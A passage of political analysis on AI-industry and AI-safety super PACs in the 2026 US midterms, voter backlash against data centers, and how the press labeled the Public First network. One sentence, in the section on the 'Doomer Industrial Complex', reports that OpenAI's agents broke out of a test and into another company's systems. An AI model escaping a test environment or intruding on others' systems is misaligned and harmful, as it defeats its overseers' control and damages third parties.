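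Several winning Democrats campaigned on data centers. Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new ones, and Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers." Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. It probably did in Ohio, where many communities were voting on data centers. Texas is weaker evidence because Democrats there also won a Senate seat and many state offices.

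Tech Oversight argued that the ads themselves are evidence, because campaigns test their messages before spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on them, and more than 130 campaigns had concluded that attacking technology companies would help. The ads are a good reason to think the message was popular, but they are less convincing evidence that it changed results, since consultants copy one another and most of the ads tied the industry to the cost of living or corruption, which already angered voters. Ricketts won even though one of the ads attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

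None of this necessarily showed support for AI safety. A person can vote against a data center because of noise, water use or electric bills and have no opinion on whether AI developers should test their models. Public First took no position on data centers, so it could hardly claim as its own the issue that most clearly influenced voters.

### What the exit poll can show

Gage reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their choice. That is surprisingly high for an issue that Blue Rose Research had ranked 29th of 39 before the Manhattan primary. People may have come to care much more about it by November, but the two questions were also different. Blue Rose compared issues with one another, while voters in the exit poll could call several issues major.

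*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that even larger shares of voters named corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The poll combined AI with data centers, so its results don't distinguish fear of advanced models from dislike of a nearby data center. A loyal Democrat who disliked AI could also truthfully call it a major factor without having considered voting Republican.

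Hiscott and Hendrycks called AI's effect on congressional races unclear, although they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit if politicians believed AI had decided the election. Hashim, whose publication also gets most of its money from a funder of AI safety, thought AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. All three had a reason to exaggerate the issue's importance and did not, which makes their judgment more credible.

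The super PACs' spending is the weakest explanation for the results. Husted lost even though crypto groups spent far more to support him than any AI group spent to oppose him. Graham also lost, despite millions of dollars in support from Leading the Future. Money could have decided a very close House race, but the AI networks bought too few ads in such races to explain much of a Democratic gain of more than 40 seats.

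Public anger may have been why Leading the Future stayed out of close races in the fall. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI. If so, the backlash had already reduced the industry's influence before anyone voted. Alternatively, the group's leaders may have expected a Democratic wave and decided not to waste money on Republicans. Their unusually large spending on Graham suggests that they did not foresee how big the wave would be.

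### The networks' accounts

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," and Carson told Politico, "We showed our might." The first statement fairly describes how the industry did, but Public First did little to cause that result. Most of its own money had gone to losing candidates. The $15 million the network spent defending Bores in June supports Carson's claim better than anything it did in November.

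Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares." It has more than $20 million left, enough to continue. According to Stan, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though OpenAI's president was one of the group's largest donors.

White thought Fairshake's loss in Ohio had given lawmakers less reason to fear it, and Hashim expected them to fear the AI industry's super PACs less too. Both judgments seem right for the next year or so. But a super PAC that lost in a Democratic wave could still be dangerous in a primary or in a year when the parties are more evenly matched, and its target in Manhattan lost.

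### Bipartisanship in a Democratic Congress

The sweep made Republican votes less important for passing an AI law. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, a bill they all supported would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, compared with 13 when Democrats held 47 seats. Hashim expected that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought it would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and would override fewer state laws.

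President Trump could still veto the bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Using Hashim's numbers for the Democrats, an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Public First's case for working with both parties is therefore much weaker for a law Trump would accept, but almost as strong as before for one he would veto.

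Hashim thought Trump might accept one because he hates losing, might replace the advisers who had led the party to defeat, and would face less resistance from AI companies that wanted good relations with the new Congress. This is possible, but it would be a big change for a president who had spent a year trying to block state AI laws.

The network also has fewer Republican allies than it had planned. Four of the people it helped nominate will not be in Congress, and Blackburn is leaving the Senate. Those who remain, such as Ricketts and Josh Hawley, already had their own reasons to want some rules, so they may not need much persuading. But they can't supply 11 votes alone, and most of the Republicans who kept their seats are more likely to lose a primary than a general election. Public First's experience in Republican primaries could help it win their support, provided it asks for firmer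 commitments than it got from De La Cruz or Mealer.

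## Whether the effective altruism label stuck

By the fall of 2026, Trump administration officials and several conservative publications were attacking effective altruism by name, but news reports rarely applied the term to Public First. They usually connected the network with Anthropic instead. This coverage does not establish whether the groups were independent of the movement.

### Members of the movement and people who share its worry

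Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of ARI's contributions in 2024, so critics could fairly say that ARI depended on effective altruist money. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include two unions, is much further from the movement. It is harder to say how close Public First is to it.

In April, Transformer described the people who had given directly to the network's super PACs as "linked to the effective altruism and Bay Area AI safety community." That phrase covers people who pledge part of their income, work for the movement's organizations or call themselves effective altruists. It also covers people who worry about AI because they build it, and who happen to have friends in the movement. FEC filings don't show which group a donor belongs to.

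Donors' stated motives also don't show whether the effective altruism label fits them. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular." An effective altruist could have donated for that reason, but the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen cited much the same reason for supporting Alex Bores.

It matters whether a group's donors belong to the effective altruism movement or only share its worry about AI, because calling the group a front implies that someone else controls it. The movement may be able to steer a group that its members fund, but donors who only share a worry have no common leadership. Still, a donor who never joined the movement may have become worried because of research the movement funded.

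The evidence of members' involvement is stronger in the Bores race. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, supporters urged one another to give Bores the legal maximum, message friends in the district, hold parties and canvass. People who organize there are speaking to the movement as members. But their open volunteering for one candidate does not show that any effective altruist organization directed Public First.

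There is almost no evidence of who gave Public First Action the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs. Brad Carson mentioned nongovernmental organizations as early donors. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund could have been one of them, though nobody has shown that it was. If it was, its tax return may eventually show the gift, because a 501(c)(4) has to list its larger grants, as the fund did with its grant to ARI. A gift from an individual effective altruist would not be disclosed this way.

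Nothing known about Carson or Chris Stewart suggests that either belongs to the effective altruism movement, but some of their allies clearly did. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* lists Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, among the people who launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The best-known attack came in November 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had created Americans' distrust of AI by spending $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported the charge about two weeks before Carson and Stewart announced Public First, so Sacks could not have been aiming at their super PACs, though his charge did cover the kind of money that had built ARI.

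Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years tracing the funding of groups that warn about AI. She documented hundreds of organizations and argued that much of their money came from a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source, and concluded that the ecosystem was "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one."

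The first part of her argument is stronger than the second. Many groups depend on the same few donors, and a group that wants another grant has a reason to keep them happy. But shared funding doesn't show that the donors coordinate what the groups say. Her map includes university labs and blogs as well as advocacy groups, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of the $1 billion can't have been spent on public persuasion.

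Weiss-Blatt sometimes has better evidence than a shared donor. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the technology industry. The grant's stated purpose was policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk [existential risk] community." This is evidence of an attempt to coordinate messages, but no comparable document about Public First has become public.

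Sacks went beyond the research by claiming that "propaganda money" had changed Americans' minds. As proof, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the gap to show what effect American donors had. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or people who had seen the groups' messages with people who hadn't.

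Open Philanthropy replied that it believed in technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He also argued that most people feared cheating, bias and job loss, which the billionaires did not talk about.

That last argument has become harder to defend. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 63% of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, a fear effective altruists had long talked about. But that July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, which gave people a reason to be afraid that did not depend on anyone's publicity budget.

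### The attacks of 2026

In the spring, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, which treated effective altruist donors and "the people behind Anthropic" as one political operation. The paper said they had already spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. It put their political giving at $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

These figures don't support the title very well. About 86% of the money was promised rather than spent, largely through pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their wealth. Political donations made up little more than 1% of the total. The donors included Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn cofounder, former OpenAI board member and longtime Democratic donor who is not known as an effective altruist. Counting donors like him makes the political total larger and more Democratic.

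The 99.8% figure also leaves only about $1.2 million for everyone except Democrats, but Public First's Republican super PAC had received more than that from the network's nonprofit by the end of March. Perhaps Bull Moose left out money whose original donors were secret. That would be reasonable, but readers could then learn little from its figure about a network that hid most of its donors and gave to both parties.

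Bull Moose Project worded its press release less carefully than its summary, saying that the groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes." Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for most of that sum and is a large funder of global health.

*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, pointed out that Bull Moose had hidden connections of its own. It shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees, and has financial ties to it. The post also criticized the New York Post for covering the report with a quote from Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, without saying that Leading the Future funds his group. Bull Moose's evidence should be judged on its merits, but readers of the New York Post could not tell that one side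 of a lobbying fight was commenting on the other.

Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (August 2026) predicted that when OpenAI and Anthropic went public, well over $100 billion pledged to philanthropy would become available, and that much of it would go through effective altruist organizations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It described effective altruism as a movement that "asks americans to care less about america."

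The forecast is believable. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main channels for the new money. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, which is not an effective altruist organization. But philanthropic wealth is a poor measure of election money, because a tax-exempt charity cannot legally support candidates. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, mostly to causes unrelated to AI super PACs. The donors could still spend other money on politics, as Moskovitz has done, and even a small share of $100 billion would be a very large sum.

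In October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to build support for slowing AI. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, focused on an open letter that about 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organize it. The evidence against Guidelight's two leaders is worth separating:

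| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. | Hedley took part in the movement. |
| Hedley worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. | Very little, because FTX had collapsed in 2022, before Hedley held that job. |
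| Steven Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. | Very little, because that group is known for promoting technological progress. |
| Adler gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Wang traces through Public First Action to Anthropic. | Adler supported the PAC. Anthropic had forbidden the use of its money in elections. |

Hedley's history is good evidence of a personal tie, but it doesn't show that Hedley or Adler planned the campaign in advance. The letter openly credited the two nonprofits. A campaign engineered by effective altruists would not by itself explain why so many employees of rival companies signed.

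Conservative journalists applied the same method to the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets including NBC News and Bloomberg and gets money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders. The article found that the 16 fellows in 2025 often wrote about AI's dangers. But its examples included deepfakes, cheating and data centers' energy use, which worry many people outside the movement, and it conceded that bad news attracts more readers. Tarbell's director replied that neither the center nor its donors control what fellows write. The concern about donor influence is still reasonable, and a critic could raise it about Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving and whose tracker has supplied many of the figures on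 AI election money, though anyone can check those figures against FEC filings.

The administration joined in that September. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous." Forlini reports that members of the movement are an easy target for Republicans, since 70% of those who answered a 2024 survey leaned left. These officials also had a motive that had little to do with elections, which was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

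### Why Leading the Future mostly used other words

Leading the Future had the most to gain from attaching the effective altruism label to Public First, but its own statements used other terms. At its launch, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China, along with "those who support that agenda," according to Fortune (2025). It later referred to "doomerism" and Anthropic's money.

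"Doomer" has an advantage over "effective altruist" as a label because even people who have never heard it can guess that it's an insult. Critics who use it also make no claim about who funds whom, so they need no evidence. Leamer of Build American AI spoke of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism," which is close to Sacks's charge but doesn't name effective altruism.

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's campaign page against the super PAC Leading the Future, repeats a claim that the super PAC ran a fake account called "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence. The page presents this as an allegation, but if true, it would be a far worse deception than a misleading label.

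### How 20 news reports described Public First

A small sample of 20 news reports from 14 outlets, published between the November 2025 launch and late October 2026, gives a rough idea of which names reporters used. The count covers headlines, summaries and short passages, where a label would most shape a reader's impression.

| Description of the network or its money | Reports |
|---|---|
| Tied to Anthropic or its chief executive | 12 |
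| "Safety" or "safeguards" | 9 |
| "Bipartisan" | 4 |
| "Dark money" | 1 |
| "Effective altruist" | 0 |

Some reports appear in more than one row, and four appear in none. Four of the 20 reports came out before Anthropic's first gift. Twelve of the other 16 mentioned the company or its chief executive in connection with the network.

The sample is not random, and seven of the reports came from Axios and the Washington Examiner. Three of the four uses of "bipartisan" came from Axios, in nearly the same sentence each time. The fourth was in a launch story that the Institute for Family Studies reposted. A longer article could have mentioned effective altruism further down, so the counts are minimums. The sample excludes opinion pieces, trackers and specialist publications such as Transformer, which used "dark money" and connected the named donors with effective altruism in the same article.

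Even so, 12 to zero is a wide gap. The Wall Street Journal came closest to using the label. Its report on the launch, quoted by Pixel Envy, said that nonprofits tied to effective altruism had championed some of the state AI policies in dispute, but it did not say that Public First was one of those nonprofits. Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* called the network's funds "anti-AI PAC money," which is wrong in a different way because many of the donors build AI for a living.

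The Washington Examiner's choice of words is especially significant because the paper had investigated effective altruist funding of journalists, government fellows and state lobbying. In July, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) called the group a "watchdog", a term it might have chosen for itself. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published the day before, also used neutral language.

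Reporters had treated Mark Beall's super PAC differently two years earlier. VentureBeat's reporter first spoke to Beall for a story about a "web" of effective altruists in Washington, and then asked whether he would seek their money. Public First had two former members of Congress who could speak to reporters, and from February 2026 reporters could also write about its gift from Anthropic. The secrecy of its other donors probably also helped it avoid the label, because reporters could not have shown that effective altruists gave most of the remaining money.

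### Few voters knew the term

The best poll on public awareness of effective altruism predates all the super PACs. Rethink Priorities, a research group that grew out of effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy," a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1% to 2% showed any real knowledge of it.

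Between 20% and 28% of the people who knew the term "effective altruism" had a negative view of the movement, so at most about six in every thousand adults both knew what it was and disliked it. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on perhaps a hundred people in the sample, but even a share several times larger would rarely decide an election.

Among people who did not know the term, 57% liked a short description of the movement and 7% disliked it. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats, though half of them responded positively. The description was friendly and began with evidence and charity, so the results show how people might react if a member introduced the movement, rather than a critic such as Sacks.

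Bankman-Fried was much better known than effective altruism. About 20% of adults said they had heard of him, and most of those adults were probably telling the truth, since hardly anyone claimed to recognize an invented person. This helps explain why the mailers against Bores used Bankman-Fried's name rather than the term "effective altruism", which they would first have had to explain.

Awareness of effective altruism has probably risen since the Pentagon began its campaign. Fear of AI also grew during that time, according to Forlini, so the attacks evidently did not persuade most people that effective altruists had invented the danger. The label could still matter in Washington, where a few hundred staff members and officials know what it means. ARI, which lobbies those people and names Coefficient Giving as a funder, had more to lose from the label than a super PAC advertising to voters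 in San Antonio.

### "Anthropic-backed" took its place

Journalists identified the network by Anthropic's name from early on. By February 20, 2026, the name had appeared in the headline of Bellan (2026), *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*. The New York Times later called the contest "effectively a proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*. After Bores lost, a headline on Fortune's *Political donations* page reported that the winner had told both companies "to get lost." Gage, writing for political organizers after the election, also called the network "Anthropic-funded" and placed it in an "AI Safety" faction.

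This label probably hurt Public First more with voters than "effective altruist" would have. It implies that the donors want to make money, which contradicts the network's claim to represent the public, while the older label mainly implies that they hold odd beliefs. It was also easy for Democrats to use, because voters could understand it without knowing any philosophy. Nida Allam in North Carolina and Micah Lasher in Manhattan both attacked AI companies' money.

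Anthropic's name caused a different problem with Republicans. Trump had called the company's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs," and Sacks had accused it of "sophisticated regulatory capture," meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. A Republican candidate who accepted the network's help risked being associated with a company that the president had tried to remove from government. Several accepted the help anyway, so the risk can't have been prohibitive.

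But Anthropic's name also made the network look rich, which an effective altruist label would not have done. By October, Leading the Future was the one struggling to raise money. It had reported no new donations for the third quarter, while the safety groups had become "a major funding force," according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

There is no way to measure either effect in votes, because the races in which candidates attacked AI money turned on much else besides.

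Some coverage used broader labels that did not distinguish between the two sides. Sledge wrote about "artificial intelligence super PACs," and Campaign Legal Center grouped Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI," comparing them with the oil and drug industries. This may be the most damaging description for Public First, because it makes a group that wants to restrain the industry look like part of the industry. Campaign finance watchdogs have good reason to use it, since a company can corrupt politics whether it asks for rules or opposes them.

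Some activists on the left did not accept the effective altruism label. QuitGPT gathered more than 50 organizations, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. QuitGPT called it a super PAC built by "ChatGPT & Palantir," though the known donors are leaders of OpenAI and Palantir, not the companies themselves.

The two labels may also become harder to separate. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, and the company's founders may soon give away fortunes through Coefficient Giving. Some people who fear AI already object to the connection. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should lead instead. A year earlier, Sacks had accused effective altruists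 of turning the public against the AI industry.
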